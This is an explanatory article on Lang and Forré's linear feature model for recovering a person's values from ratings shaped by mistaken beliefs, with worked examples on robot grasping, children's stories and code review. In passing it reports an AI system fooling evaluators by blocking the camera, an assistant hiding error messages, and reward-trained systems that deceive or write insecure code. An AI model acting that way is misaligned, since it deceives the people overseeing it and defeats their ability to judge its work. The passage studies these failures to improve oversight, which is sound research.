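# Inferring What a Person Values from Ratings Based on Mistaken or Partial Beliefs: The Linear Feature Model

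## How a rating is modelled as a weighted sum of believed features

The linear feature model describes mathematically how a person's ratings of an AI system's behaviour depend on what the person values and what they believe the system did. It is meant to recover the person's values from the ratings even when those beliefs are wrong. Lang and Forré (2025) proposed it in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* as a contribution to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

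OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray, describes an early example of ratings based on a mistaken belief. Human evaluators trained a simulated robot to grasp objects by watching pairs of short video clips and picking the better one. The robot instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. In Lang and Forré's account, the object is a ball, and the evaluators rewarded the robot because they believed that the hand had the ball. OpenAI dealt with the problem by drawing thick white lines into the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

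That remedy corrects the evaluator's mistaken belief. For cases in which nobody can correct it, Lang and Forré propose finding out what the evaluator believed and interpreting the score in light of that belief.

A trajectory is the complete sequence of states and actions in one course of behaviour. For the robot, that means where the hand and the ball were at every moment and how the hand moved. The return function gives each trajectory its true value to the person, which is what a developer would like to know. An observation is what the person sees and rates. Here it is a clip from one camera, though it could also be a whole trajectory or a test example. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to use such judgements, developers fit a reward model to them and then train the AI system to score well on that model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep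 Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots with human feedback on about 0.1% of the agents' interactions. Needing so little feedback is much of the method's appeal, but it also means that evaluators' mistaken beliefs about a few clips affect the scoring of a great deal of behaviour that no one looks at.

### Two sums with the same feature rewards

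A feature is any property of behaviour that the evaluator cares about, such as "the hand holds the ball". Every trajectory has a true strength for every feature. The strength is 1 or 0 if the property is either present or absent, and it can be a count if the property can happen repeatedly. Some features come in degrees. After seeing an observation, the evaluator also has a believed strength for each feature. The feature reward is the value the evaluator puts on one unit of the feature, and it is negative for things the evaluator dislikes.

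Write s for true strengths, b for believed strengths and r for feature rewards, with n features in all. The two formulas are then:

| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| True return of a trajectory | s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ |
| Rating of an observation | b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ + … + bₙrₙ |

(Anyone who goes on to the paper will meet other names. Lang and Forré call the map from trajectories to true strengths the "ontology", the map from observations to believed strengths the "feature belief function", and the list of feature rewards the "reward object".)

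An example with invented numbers shows how the two sums can differ for the robot hand. Suppose the evaluator values a grasp of the ball at 10 and each knock against the table at −4. In the first clip, the hand hovers in front of the ball without grasping it and knocks the table once. In the second, it grasps the ball clumsily and knocks the table twice. The evaluator counts the knocks correctly in both clips and is certain that the hand grasps the ball in the second, but is also 90% sure that it does so in the first.

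| Clip | True strengths (grasp, knocks) | True return | Believed strengths (grasp, knocks) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering | 0, 1 | 0 − 4 = −4 | 0.9, 1 | 9 − 4 = 5 |
| Clumsy grasp | 1, 2 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 1, 2 | 10 − 8 = 2 |

The clumsy grasp is 6 points better than hovering by the evaluator's own values, but the evaluator rates it 3 points lower. A developer who treats the ratings as returns will therefore train the hand to hover instead of grasp.

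*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a closely related model in which developers run ordinary RLHF on judgements from people who see only part of what happened. Suppose each trajectory always produces the same observation. The paper proves that any policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is optimal by those judgements but not truly optimal makes its results look better than they are, sacrifices real performance to make a good impression, or does both.

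The linear feature model assumes that the r's are the same in both rows of the first table, so all of the evaluator's error goes into b. An evaluator who forgets about knocks while scoring still fits the formula, with a believed strength of zero for knocks. But an evaluator whose values shift from one clip to the next does not fit it, and neither does one who scores at random.

### Why not just ask for the true return?

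The model is needed because people can't write down the true return of a trajectory. Lang and Forré give three reasons why they can't, and a different part of the model addresses each.

People may lack information, as with the camera angle in the robot example. Lang and colleagues imagine another case, in which an AI assistant installing graphics drivers runs into an error and redirects the error message to a place where the user never sees it. In the model, the person therefore rates an observation instead of a trajectory. Believed strengths depend only on the observation, so two trajectories that look identical to the person must receive the same rating, however much their true returns differ.

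Evaluators may also lack the competence to judge what they observe. Someone reading the full text of a long proof in a field they have never studied still can't tell whether the third lemma holds. The model therefore keeps believed feature strengths separate from true ones even when the evaluator observes the entire trajectory.

The third obstacle is that people have no direct access to their own feature rewards. Long before RLHF, Abbeel and Ng (2004) illustrated this with driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They could drive, and they could list what matters in driving, such as following distance, the curb, pedestrians, a reasonable speed, and not too many lane changes. But they did not believe they could write down how much each of these should count against the others. The linear feature model therefore treats the feature rewards as unknown. The evaluator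 supplies only ratings, and the developer infers the feature rewards from them.

This third answer assumes that the ratings behave as though they came from a fixed set of exact weights, even though the evaluator could not state them. This could be true, since people apply grammar rules they cannot state. But it is a substantive assumption about human judgement, and the algebra provides no evidence for or against it.

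### The belief model

Lang and Forré collect their assumptions under the name of a belief model. It consists of:

- the list of features;
- the true strength of each feature in every trajectory;
- the believed strength of each feature given every observation;
- the set of feature rewards that the developer allows in advance.

The developer treats all of this as known and also has the ratings. The only unknown is which of the allowed lists of feature rewards is the evaluator's. With that list, the developer can use the first formula to calculate the true return of any trajectory, including unrated ones.

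At its widest, the allowed set contains every list of n numbers. A developer who already knows something about the evaluator's values can narrow it. For example, if a robot has two hands and the evaluator clearly doesn't care which one does the grasping, the developer can allow only lists that give "left-hand grasp" and "right-hand grasp" the same reward, which leaves one fewer number to find.

The two middle items, the true strengths and the believed strengths, are the difficult ones to obtain. In a simulator, the true strengths are easy to get because the program already tracks whether the fingers touch the ball. No such record exists for a legal memorandum or a research plan. The believed strengths are facts about someone's mind. A developer could ask evaluators whether they think the hand has the ball, but asking such questions about ten thousand features would be impractical. Later cases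 relax the requirement to know the believed strengths by using a different belief model in place of the evaluator's own.

When a developer knows the true strengths, telling the evaluator is often the best option, and the white lines in the robot simulation came close to doing that. The model is useful when this isn't possible, either because the ratings have already been collected and the evaluators are no longer available, or because the true strengths exist only in a form a person can't take in, such as thousands of numbers inside a computer program.

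### Reward functions as a special case

In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each step of behaviour, and the return is the sum of these numbers, usually discounted so that later steps count for less. Lang and Forré show that this is a special case of the linear feature model, with a very long list of features.

A transition is a step from one state to the next by way of some action. Each possible transition can be treated as a feature. Its true strength in a trajectory is the number of times it occurs, with each occurrence discounted according to when it happens, and its feature reward is the reward that the reward function assigns to it. Multiplying each transition's strength by its reward and adding the results gives the same total as adding the discounted rewards step by step, because it only groups together the steps that share a transition and therefore a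 reward.

For example, a robot moves from A to B, back to A, and to B again. Each move from A to B earns 5, the move back earns −1, and each step counts for 0.9 times the one before. Adding up the steps gives a return of 5 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 5 = 8.15. Grouping the steps by transition gives the same return, because "A to B" has strength 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 and "B to A" has strength 0.9, and 1.81 × 5 + 0.9 × (−1) = 8.15. If an evaluator sees only the first two moves and thinks there is a 50% chance that the robot made the third, the believed strength of "A to B" is its expected discounted count, 1 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 1.405.

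So the linear feature model can express everything an ordinary reward function can. It can also be more concise, since a world with 100 states and 4 actions has up to 40,000 transitions, while a person may care about only six properties. And it can include properties of a whole trajectory, such as "the hand finished where it started", which can't be determined from any single transition unless the states record the starting point.

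### What linearity buys

Evaluators are usually unsure which sequence of states lies behind what they observe. Lang and colleagues' 2024 model describes this uncertainty in full by representing the evaluator's belief as a probability distribution over state sequences. The evaluator judges an observation by its expected return, which is the average of the returns of the possible sequences, weighted by their probabilities.

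If returns are sums over features, most of that distribution turns out to be superfluous. Say the evaluator gives probability p to one trajectory and q to another, and there are two features. The expected return is

p(s₁r₁ + s₂r₂) + q(s₁′r₁ + s₂′r₂),

where the primes mark the second trajectory. Collect the terms by feature instead and it becomes

(ps₁ + qs₁′)r₁ + (ps₂ + qs₂′)r₂.

The brackets contain the expected strength of each feature, and the rating depends on p and q only through these values. The same regrouping works for any number of trajectories and features, whether or not the features are independent.

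Two evaluators can hold very different beliefs about what happened and still give the same rating. For example, one might think it equally likely that the hand grasped the ball and knocked the table four times, or that it did neither. The other might think it equally likely that the hand grasped the ball without knocking the table, or that it missed the ball and knocked the table four times. Both expect half a grasp and two knocks, so with feature rewards of 10 per grasp and −4 per knock, both give a rating of 5 − 8 = −3.

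With 10 possible states and trajectories 20 states long, a full distribution needs up to 10²⁰ probabilities, while expected strengths need only one number per feature. Expected strengths are also a more believable description of a person, who watches a clip and thinks "it's probably got the ball" without assigning a probability to every possible trajectory. Lang and Forré therefore define a belief as a list of feature strengths from the outset, and a full distribution is one way to arrive at such a list. Their model still includes the earlier one as a special case. If each trajectory is its own feature, with strength 1 when that trajectory happens and 0 otherwise, then the believed strengths are the trajectories' probabilities and the feature rewards are their returns.

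Whether a reward function is a weighted sum of features depends on what counts as a feature. For comparison with their learned backflip, the OpenAI researchers wrote a reward function by hand that multiplied the backward roll by a weighted sum that included height. This function is not a weighted sum of roll and height, but it can be written as a weighted sum if "roll times height" counts as a feature. The model then needs the evaluator's expected value for that product, which the expected roll and expected height alone don't determine. A later section covers the separate dispute over whether people's values are additive at all.

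### Where the linear form comes from

The weighted sum predates RLHF and goes back at least to inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from someone's behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) used a table of rewards for problems with finitely many states, and a linear approximation for problems where the number of states may be infinite and a table can't list them all. The Gradient's explainer *Learning from humans* (2018) writes the approximation as R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s), with a weight α for each feature φ, and gives the example of storing a car's average speed instead of its location at every time-step.

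Ng and Russell also found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a problem the linear feature model inherits. The extreme case, as The Gradient points out, is the reward function that is zero everywhere, which fits anyone's behaviour because every way of acting is optimal for it.

Abbeel and Ng worked around this by assuming that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features. They used the same regrouping as above to show that a policy's value depends only on its expected feature totals. A learner whose expected totals are close to the expert's must therefore perform about as well as the expert, whatever the weights are, as long as they are not too large. The learner can drive like the expert without ever finding out the weights.

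That approach needs an expert who can do the task. In scalable oversight, the person can score the AI system's behaviour, though not always correctly, but could not have produced it, so there is no expert to match. The developer also does not want to copy feature totals that score well under the evaluator's mistaken beliefs, and so needs to know the feature rewards themselves, or at least enough about them to determine the true returns.

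### Span and kernel

How much ratings reveal about feature rewards is a question in linear algebra, and two terms from that subject come up throughout.

The span of some lists of numbers is every list you can make by multiplying each one by a number and adding the results. The believed strengths for the clumsy grasp were (1, 2). This list alone spans only its multiples, such as (2, 4) and (−3, −6), which do not include (0, 1). Adding the believed strengths for the hovering clip, (0.9, 1), expands the span to every pair of numbers. For example, 1.125 × (1, 2) − 1.25 × (0.9, 1) = (0, 1). If the second list had been (3, 6), the span would not have grown, because (3, 6) is a multiple of (1, 2).

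A linear map turns one list of numbers into another by multiplying and adding, and its kernel is the set of inputs it turns into zeros. Here the map turns feature rewards into ratings. If the clumsy grasp is the only observation, the map is r₁ + 2r₂, and its kernel consists of all multiples of (2, −1), since 2 − 2 = 0. Adding anything in the kernel to the feature rewards leaves the rating unchanged. Rewards of (10, −4) and (12, −5) both give the clumsy grasp a rating of 2, although the true return of the hovering clip is −4 under the first and −5 under the second. A rating for the hovering clip would distinguish the two, because it would be 5 under the first and 5.8 under the second. With both ratings, the kernel contains only (0, 0).

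More ratings do not always help. Suppose there is a third feature, scratches on the table, and the evaluator assumes that every knock leaves exactly one scratch. The believed strengths for the two clips are now (1, 2, 2) and (0.9, 1, 1), and the second and third numbers will be equal in any further clip. The kernel will therefore contain (0, 1, −1) however many ratings are collected. An evaluator who weights a knock at −1 and a scratch at −3 gives the same scores as one who weights a knock at −3 and a scratch at −1. But a trajectory with one knock and no scratch, whose true strengths are (0, 1, 0), has a true return of −1 for the first evaluator and −3 for the second. The returns can differ because these true strengths lie outside the span of the believed ones, where the second and third numbers are always equal. The recovery theorem in the children's stories case relies on this link between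 span and kernel.

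## Children's stories: four ratings that determine the whole return function

Lang and Forré illustrate successful recovery of the return function with an evaluator who rates four children's stories, here called the rule-breaking, flashback, ghost and puzzle stories. The evaluator cares about rule-breaking, non-linear telling (jumps back and forth in time), scariness and moral lessons. The table shows, in that order, how strong the evaluator believes each feature is in each story. Each row gives one equation for the feature rewards r₁ to r₄.

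| Story | Believed strengths | Rating | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking | 1, 0, 0, 1 | −3 | r₁ + r₄ = −3 |
| Flashback | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | r₂ + r₄ = 1 |
| Ghost | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | r₃ + r₄ = 0 |
| Puzzle | 0, 3, 0, 2 | 4 | 3r₂ + 2r₄ = 4 |

The flashback and puzzle equations contain only r₂ and r₄, so we solve them first. Doubling the flashback equation gives 2r₂ + 2r₄ = 2, and subtracting this from the puzzle equation leaves r₂ = 2. The flashback equation then gives r₄ = −1, and the remaining equations give r₁ = −2 and r₃ = 1.

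So this evaluator likes jumps in time, mildly enjoys a scare, and dislikes both rule-breaking and moral lessons. No single rating is enough to show this. For example, the ghost story gets a 0 because the evaluator's liking for the scare and dislike of the moral cancel out, but that rating alone could be mistaken for indifference.

The calculation can still work when the evaluator is wrong about a story. Suppose the puzzle story really contains only one moral lesson, and the evaluator mistook a joke for another. Its true strengths are then (0, 3, 0, 1) and its true return is 6 − 1 = 5, although the evaluator rated it 4. The equations still give the right feature rewards because the puzzle equation uses the two moral lessons the evaluator believed were there. A developer who used the true strengths in that equation would get four wrong rewards, (−2.5, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5), that still fit all four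 ratings.

The developer needs the puzzle story's rating to determine all four rewards, even though the story has the same features as the flashback story. Each of the other stories has one moral lesson and one unit of something else, so their ratings stay the same if the reward for moral lessons goes down by 1 and the rewards for rule-breaking, non-linear telling and scariness all go up by 1. The puzzle story has two moral lessons and three jumps in time, so the same change would raise its rating from 4 to 5. A story with two of each would not have helped, because its rating would also have stayed the same.

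### Which return functions fit the same ratings

In any belief model, as with the robot clips, adding a member of the kernel to the feature rewards leaves every rating unchanged. Conversely, any two lists of feature rewards, r and r′, that fit all the ratings differ by a member of the kernel. Both lists give the same rating to every observation, so b·r = b·r′, where b is the observation's list of believed strengths and b·r is the sum b₁r₁ + … + bₙrₙ. The difference d = r′ − r therefore satisfies b·d = 0 for every observation, which means d is in the kernel.

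A developer can rule out some of these differences by narrowing the allowed set in advance. If the allowed set contains all sums and multiples of its members, the difference between two allowed lists is also in the set. The lists that give two particular features the same reward form such a set. Two candidates can then differ only by a member of the kernel that is also in the allowed set.

What matters to the developer is how such a difference affects true returns. A trajectory with true strengths s has a return of s·r under one list and s·r′ under the other, so its return changes by s·d. Lang and Forré's formula for the ambiguity follows:

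ambiguity = S(ker B ∩ V),

where B is the belief map (from feature rewards to ratings), V is the allowed set and S is the map from feature rewards to true returns. In words, take the kernel of the belief map, keep only what the allowed set permits, and work out what each remaining difference does to the return of every trajectory. Every function in the resulting set is a live possibility, because adding the corresponding d to the evaluator's actual feature rewards gives another allowed list with exactly the same ratings.

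If we remove the ghost story from the example, the other three equations still determine r₁, r₂ and r₄, but none of them contains r₃. The kernel then consists of all multiples of (0, 0, 1, 0), so by the formula the ambiguity consists of all multiples of scariness. We still know the return of any story that isn't scary, but the return of a scary one could be anything.

If the AI system never writes scary stories, it doesn't matter that the developer doesn't know r₃, because no trajectory's return depends on it. The ambiguity is therefore zero. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when its ambiguity is zero, meaning that exact ratings determine the return function even if they leave some feature rewards undetermined.

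An incomplete model may be good enough for a particular purpose. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) calls this the "ambiguity tolerance" of an application. Ambiguity is not a problem if all the reward functions compatible with the data lead to the same outcome. Without the ghost story's rating, a developer can still choose correctly between two equally scary stories, because the unknown term is the same for both.

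A follow-up, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), groups all the reward functions that a learning algorithm could converge to on the same data. These groups can take complicated forms for some kinds of data. In the linear feature model, each group is one list of feature rewards plus the allowed part of the kernel, so all the groups have the same shape. A developer can therefore work out the ambiguity from the evaluator's beliefs before seeing any ratings.

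The ambiguity is dangerous in Lang and colleagues' example of an AI assistant that installs graphics drivers. A successful installation looks the same to the user whether or not the assistant took steps to hide errors, so the user's feedback determines only an average of the two outcomes' values, weighted by how likely the user thinks each one is. A reward function that gives an arbitrarily high value to success with hiding can still fit the feedback if it gives a low enough value to success without hiding. An assistant trained on that reward function would have an incentive to hide error messages, even though the developer had modelled the user's beliefs correctly.

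Lang and colleagues also tested how much it helps to model the person's beliefs, using four small software-installation settings and a simulated person who compared outcomes instead of rating them. Ordinary RLHF missed the truly optimal policy in all four settings, while a version that took the person's beliefs into account found it in three. That version failed in a setting where the theory predicts leftover ambiguity. One of the three settings where it succeeded also had leftover ambiguity, and they attributed that success to luck.

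### Calculating returns directly from ratings

Lang and Forré's completeness theorem gives a simpler way to test whether a belief model is complete than calculating the kernel and checking every trajectory against it. If every trajectory's true strengths lie in the span of the believed strengths, the belief model is complete and each return is a fixed linear combination of ratings.

The proof takes one line. Suppose there are m rated observations with believed strengths b₁ to bₘ (each of these is now a whole list), and a trajectory's true strengths are s = c₁b₁ + … + cₘbₘ for some coefficients c₁ to cₘ. Its return is then

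s·r = c₁(b₁·r) + … + cₘ(bₘ·r),

and each bracket is a rating that the developer already has.

In one story that the evaluator has never rated, a child goes into a forbidden cellar and gets a fright, with no moral lesson. Its true strengths are (1, 0, 1, 0). Adding the strengths of the rule-breaking and ghost stories gives (1, 0, 1, 2), which is 2 too high for moral lesson. Three times the flashback story's strengths minus the puzzle story's gives (0, 0, 0, 1), a moral lesson on its own. Subtracting this twice from the first sum gives the combination in the table.

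| Story | Coefficient | Coefficient × believed strengths | Coefficient × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | −3 |
| Flashback | −6 | 0, −6, 0, −6 | −6 |
| Ghost | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Puzzle | 2 | 0, 6, 0, 4 | 8 |
| **Total** | | 1, 0, 1, 0 | −1 |

The cellar story's return is −1. Adding the feature rewards also gives −2 + 1 = −1, but the developer didn't need them. The coefficients depend only on the believed and true strengths, so for an evaluator with the same beliefs and the opposite tastes, the developer would use the same coefficients and get a return of 1.

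A developer who has the believed strengths can apply this test before asking anyone for a rating. If a planned set of stories fails, the developer can see which direction is missing and look for a story that supplies it.

If the developer allows every possible list of feature rewards, the span condition is also necessary. For any list s outside the span, there is a difference d with b·d = 0 for every observation but s·d ≠ 0. Adding d to the feature rewards would leave every rating unchanged but change the return of any trajectory with true strengths s. The developer can recover that return only by knowing something about the evaluator's values in advance.

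### A prior constraint in place of the ghost story

In Lang and Forré's next example, the developer has that kind of knowledge. The evaluator doesn't rate the ghost story, but the developer knows in advance that the reward for scariness is the negative of the reward for moral lessons (r₃ = −r₄). The ratings of the other three stories still give r₁ = −2, r₂ = 2 and r₄ = −1, so r₃ = 1, and the developer has recovered the whole return function.

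The span condition fails here because all three remaining stories have a believed scariness of 0, so no combination of them can produce a scary story. Recovery still works, with zero ambiguity, because the kernel contains only multiples of (0, 0, 1, 0), and only zero satisfies the constraint. Any other multiple would change the reward for scariness without changing the reward for moral lessons, which the developer has ruled out. So the span condition is sufficient for completeness but not necessary.

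The constraint can replace the ghost story because, written as r₃ + r₄ = 0, it is the same equation the ghost story gives in the first table. Any constraint of this kind is equivalent to an extra rating of an imaginary observation whose believed strengths are the constraint's coefficients. A developer can add these imaginary observations to the real ones and apply the span condition to the enlarged set.

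The imaginary rating might be wrong. Suppose the evaluator hates scary stories, with a reward of −3 for scariness and the other rewards unchanged. The ratings of the three remaining stories are still −3, 1 and 4, because none of them is scary. The developer again concludes that scariness is worth 1 and that the cellar story's return is −1, when it is really −2 − 3 = −5. The error grows with scariness, so a story with three units of scariness and nothing else would seem to be worth 3 when it is really worth −9.

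The developer can't detect this mistake from the data, because some choice of the four feature rewards will always fit the three ratings and the constraint perfectly. If the evaluator had also rated the ghost story, the rating would have been −3 − 1 = −4, while the constraint implies 0, and the contradiction would have exposed the mistake. It therefore makes sense to collect at least one rating that the constraint makes unnecessary. The developer then needs more ratings than the minimum, but can check the assumption.

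Some constraints come from the structure of a task rather than from knowledge of the evaluator. In Lang and colleagues' 2024 model, the true return must be a sum of rewards for individual states. One of their examples has a non-zero kernel, but none of the kernel's non-zero members can be written as such a sum. The feedback therefore still determines the return function, though only up to a constant because the feedback consists of comparisons. Relying on this constraint also seems safe only if it is true. If the person cared about a pattern across a whole software installation, such as whether the steps came in a sensible order, the developer could make the same kind of undetected mistake as with the scary stories.

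### How errors in the ratings grow

So far, the ratings have been exact. Suppose instead that the evaluator is slightly generous to the flashback story and gives it a 2 instead of a 1. With all four ratings and no constraint, the equations now give these feature rewards:

| Feature | True reward | Reward after a one-point error |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking | −2 | −5 |
| Non-linear telling | 2 | 0 |
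| Scariness | 1 | −2 |
| Moral lessons | −1 | 2 |

Two of the four have the wrong sign, and the estimated return of the cellar story falls from −1 to −7. The new rewards fit all the ratings perfectly, so the developer has no reason to suspect an error.

The coefficients show how much each rating's error matters. An error of 1 in the flashback rating changes the cellar story's estimated return by 6, because its coefficient is −6. If the four ratings have independent errors with standard deviation s, the variances add up after multiplication by the squares of the coefficients. The estimated return has a standard deviation of

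√(1² + 6² + 1² + 2²) × s = √42 × s ≈ 6.5s.

The ratings run from −3 to 4, and a typical error of half a point in each one produces a typical error of more than 3 points in the estimate for the cellar story. If the evaluator had to give whole numbers, rounding alone could put each rating off by 0.5 and the estimate off by as much as 0.5 × (1 + 6 + 1 + 2) = 5.

The coefficients are large because the flashback and puzzle stories are so similar. Only the difference between their ratings separates the value of a jump in time from the value of a moral lesson, and small errors can outweigh that difference. If the puzzle story had believed strengths of (0, 10, 0, 9), the two stories would have even more similar proportions. The four ratings would still determine every return, but the error for the cellar story would rise to about 20s. If the evaluator instead replaced the puzzle story with one that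 had only a moral lesson, the error would fall to about 2.4s.

The constraint reduces the error only slightly. Using it in place of the ghost story's rating removes one source of noise, but that rating's coefficient was only 1, so the error falls from √42 × s to √41 × s. Most of the noise comes from the flashback story's rating.

A more obvious remedy is to ask the evaluator to rate the cellar story itself. If the evaluator understood it correctly, the error would be s. If the evaluator instead sees a moral lesson that isn't there (perhaps that children should stay out of cellars), the believed strengths are (1, 0, 1, 1) and the exact rating is −2. The developer can double this rating and subtract the ratings of the rule-breaking and ghost stories, which gives −4 + 3 − 0 = −1, the correct return. The error is then √(4 + 1 + 1) × s ≈ 2.4s. A rating based on a mistaken belief is therefore less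 useful than one based on a correct belief, but much better than no rating of that story.

The developer may also be wrong about what the evaluator believed. Suppose the ratings are exact, but the developer records that the evaluator believed the puzzle story had 2.5 moral lessons instead of 2. The solution becomes r₂ = 3 and r₄ = −2, with r₁ = −1 and r₃ = 2. The cellar story's return is then 1 instead of −1, so the evaluator appears to like a story they dislike.

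Lang and colleagues prove that, in their 2024 model, small errors in the developer's description of the evaluator's beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred return function, provided there is no ambiguity and the description is close enough to correct. Their bound also depends on the size of an inverse matrix built from the beliefs, which is large when the observations are nearly redundant. How accurate the description must be therefore depends on which observations the evaluator judged. With stories as similar as the flashback and puzzle stories, the developer would need to know the evaluator's beliefs quite precisely.

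### Enough information and enough data

Lang and Forré's completeness theorem concerns only identifiability, which is whether exact ratings would determine the return function. They treat this separately from accuracy, which is how close a developer gets with a limited number of noisy ratings. A belief model is either complete or not, but accuracy comes in degrees, and a developer with a complete model can still estimate the return function very inaccurately.

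More data improves accuracy if the errors are independent. When the evaluator rates each of the four stories k times and the developer averages the results, the cellar story's error falls to 6.5s/√k. Bringing it down to s takes 42 ratings of each story, or 168 in total. It is cheaper to concentrate on the stories with large coefficients. The same accuracy takes only 100 ratings if the evaluator rates the flashback story 60 times, the puzzle story 20 times and the other two 10 times each. (This assumes that a person can rate the same story 60 times with a fresh error each time, which is doubtful. In practice, a developer would use different stories with the same believed strengths.)

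Averaging doesn't remove an error that the evaluator makes every time. If the evaluator adds one point to every rating, the cellar story's estimate changes by 1 − 6 + 1 + 2 = −2, so leniency toward all the stories makes this one look worse. Repeating the same ratings also doesn't fix an incomplete model. Without the ghost story or the constraint, even a million ratings of the other three stories would leave the value of scariness as uncertain as before.

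Research on ordinary RLHF has studied accuracy in more detail, usually with a linear reward. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) calls the linear reward assumption "widely used" and assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of a prompt and response. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) cites a standard result for data in which the learner observes rewards directly. The estimation error for a new item grows with the length of its feature vector, measured using the inverse of a matrix that summarises the features in the data. A feature adds more to this length when the data covers it poorly. With the four story ratings, and without the small correction term that the paper adds to the matrix, this length is √42 for the cellar story, the same number as before.

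These results use the same list of features for each item to learn the weights and to predict its reward. In the linear feature model, the developer learns from believed strengths but predicts with true ones, so good coverage depends on how well the believed strengths cover the true ones. A developer could show the evaluator thousands of stories without morals, but if the evaluator always finds a moral in them, none of the believed strengths will describe a story without one. The developer can still work out the returns of such stories by subtraction, as with the cellar story, but this makes the errors larger.

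Accuracy also improves slowly when people give comparisons instead of ratings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists a bound for linear rewards on how far a learned policy falls short of the best one. The bound is proportional to √((d + log(1/δ))/n), where d is the number of features, n is the amount of data and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. Halving the bound takes four times as much data, and each added feature raises the amount needed. In the linear feature model, a longer list of features is more likely to include everything the evaluator cares about, but it also makes the feature rewards harder to estimate.

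A small average error can still be harmful once a developer trains an AI system on the estimate. Training favours behaviour with a high estimated return, including behaviour whose estimate is too high. Lang and Forré note that regret, the shortfall from the best achievable return, can grow as a policy is optimised. In the example with the one-point error, the developer's estimate for moral lessons was 2 instead of −1. A system trained on that estimate would fill its stories with morals. A story with ten moral lessons and nothing else would have an estimated return of 20 and a true return of −10.

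Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a result of this kind for comparisons. When the true reward is linear, the usual maximum likelihood estimate converges to it, but a policy trained on that estimate can fail. They propose pessimism, which means scoring a policy by a cautious estimate of its value that allows for uncertainty in the data. They show that this gives better policies if the data covers the relevant behaviour well enough.

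A rough version of pessimism would keep the developer from choosing the story with ten moral lessons. Suppose the developer knows that the ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and subtracts one standard deviation from every estimated return. The estimated reward for a moral lesson is three times the flashback rating minus the puzzle rating, so its standard deviation is √(9 + 1) ≈ 3.2. With ten moral lessons, the story has an estimated return of 20 and a standard deviation of about 32, so its cautious estimate is 20 − 32 = −12. The evaluator rated the puzzle story directly, so its estimated return of 4 has a standard deviation of only 1, and its cautious estimate is 3. The developer would choose the puzzle story, which is worth 4 if the evaluator saw it correctly.

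## Code review: an evaluator who overlooks a security flaw

In the children's stories case, the developer recovered all four feature rewards even though the evaluator misread one story. Lang and Forré also describe a mistake that makes recovery impossible. An evaluator rates blocks of code and cares about vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block contains a vulnerability that the evaluator doesn't notice.

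Lang and Forré give the believed strengths but no feature rewards, so suppose the rewards are −10, −2, 1 and 4, in the same order as the strengths in the table. Validity can be read as the number of functions in the block that work as intended.

| Block | True strengths | Believed strengths | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | −2 + 4 = 2 |
| Simple | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
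| Messy | 0, 3, 0, 2 | 0, 3, 0, 2 | −6 + 8 = 2 |
| Hidden-flaw | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 4 |

By the evaluator's own values, the hidden-flaw block is worth −10 + 4 = −6, which is ten points below its rating.

The four ratings determine the rewards for syntax errors, simplicity and validity, but not the reward for vulnerabilities, because the believed strength of that feature is 0 in every row. In the ambiguity formula, the kernel contains every multiple of (1, 0, 0, 0). Lang and Forré point out that a return function that rewards vulnerabilities therefore also fits the feedback. All four ratings would be the same if the reward for vulnerabilities were +10 instead of −10.

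The value of scariness was unknown in the same way when the developer had no rating for the ghost story. In that case the evaluator had never seen a scary story, but this evaluator has rated vulnerable code without noticing the flaw. A developer who checks only that the data include some vulnerable code will wrongly think the feature is covered.

### Assuming that the evaluator saw everything

Suppose a developer doesn't account for the evaluator's oversight and puts the true strengths into the equations. The typo and messy blocks give r₄ = 4, as before. The hidden-flaw block now gives r₁ + r₄ = 4, so r₁ = 0, and the developer concludes that the evaluator doesn't mind vulnerabilities.

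The developer can't detect this mistake from the data, because the inferred rewards fit all four ratings exactly. The span condition also seems to hold, because the true strengths of the four blocks span every list of four numbers. A developer who knows about the missed flaw can't work out r₁ from these ratings either, but knows that the ratings don't determine it.

The mistake matters once the developer trains an AI system on the result. A simple block with one working function and a vulnerability has a true return of −10 + 1 + 4 = −5. The developer who took the ratings at face value estimates it at 5. That is higher than the 4 for a secure block that works but isn't simple, so the system would learn to write simple, insecure code.

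### Adding a flaw that the evaluator notices

To fix this, Lang and Forré add one more block, here called the obvious-flaw block. It has the same true strengths as the hidden-flaw block, (1, 0, 0, 1), but the evaluator notices the vulnerability and rates the block −10 + 4 = −6. Since r₄ = 4, the developer gets r₁ = −6 − 4 = −10. The evaluator is still wrong about the hidden-flaw block, but as in the puzzle story, this does no harm if the developer uses the believed strengths.

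A developer who assumes the evaluator's beliefs are correct can't find feature rewards that fit both flawed blocks, because the blocks have identical true strengths but ratings of −6 and 4. The usual compromise is least squares, which picks the rewards with the smallest sum of squared errors. The other three blocks can still be fit exactly, so least squares gives both flawed blocks the average of their ratings, −1, and the estimate of r₁ is −1 − 4 = −5.

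| Developer's assumption | Reward for vulnerabilities without the obvious-flaw block | With it |
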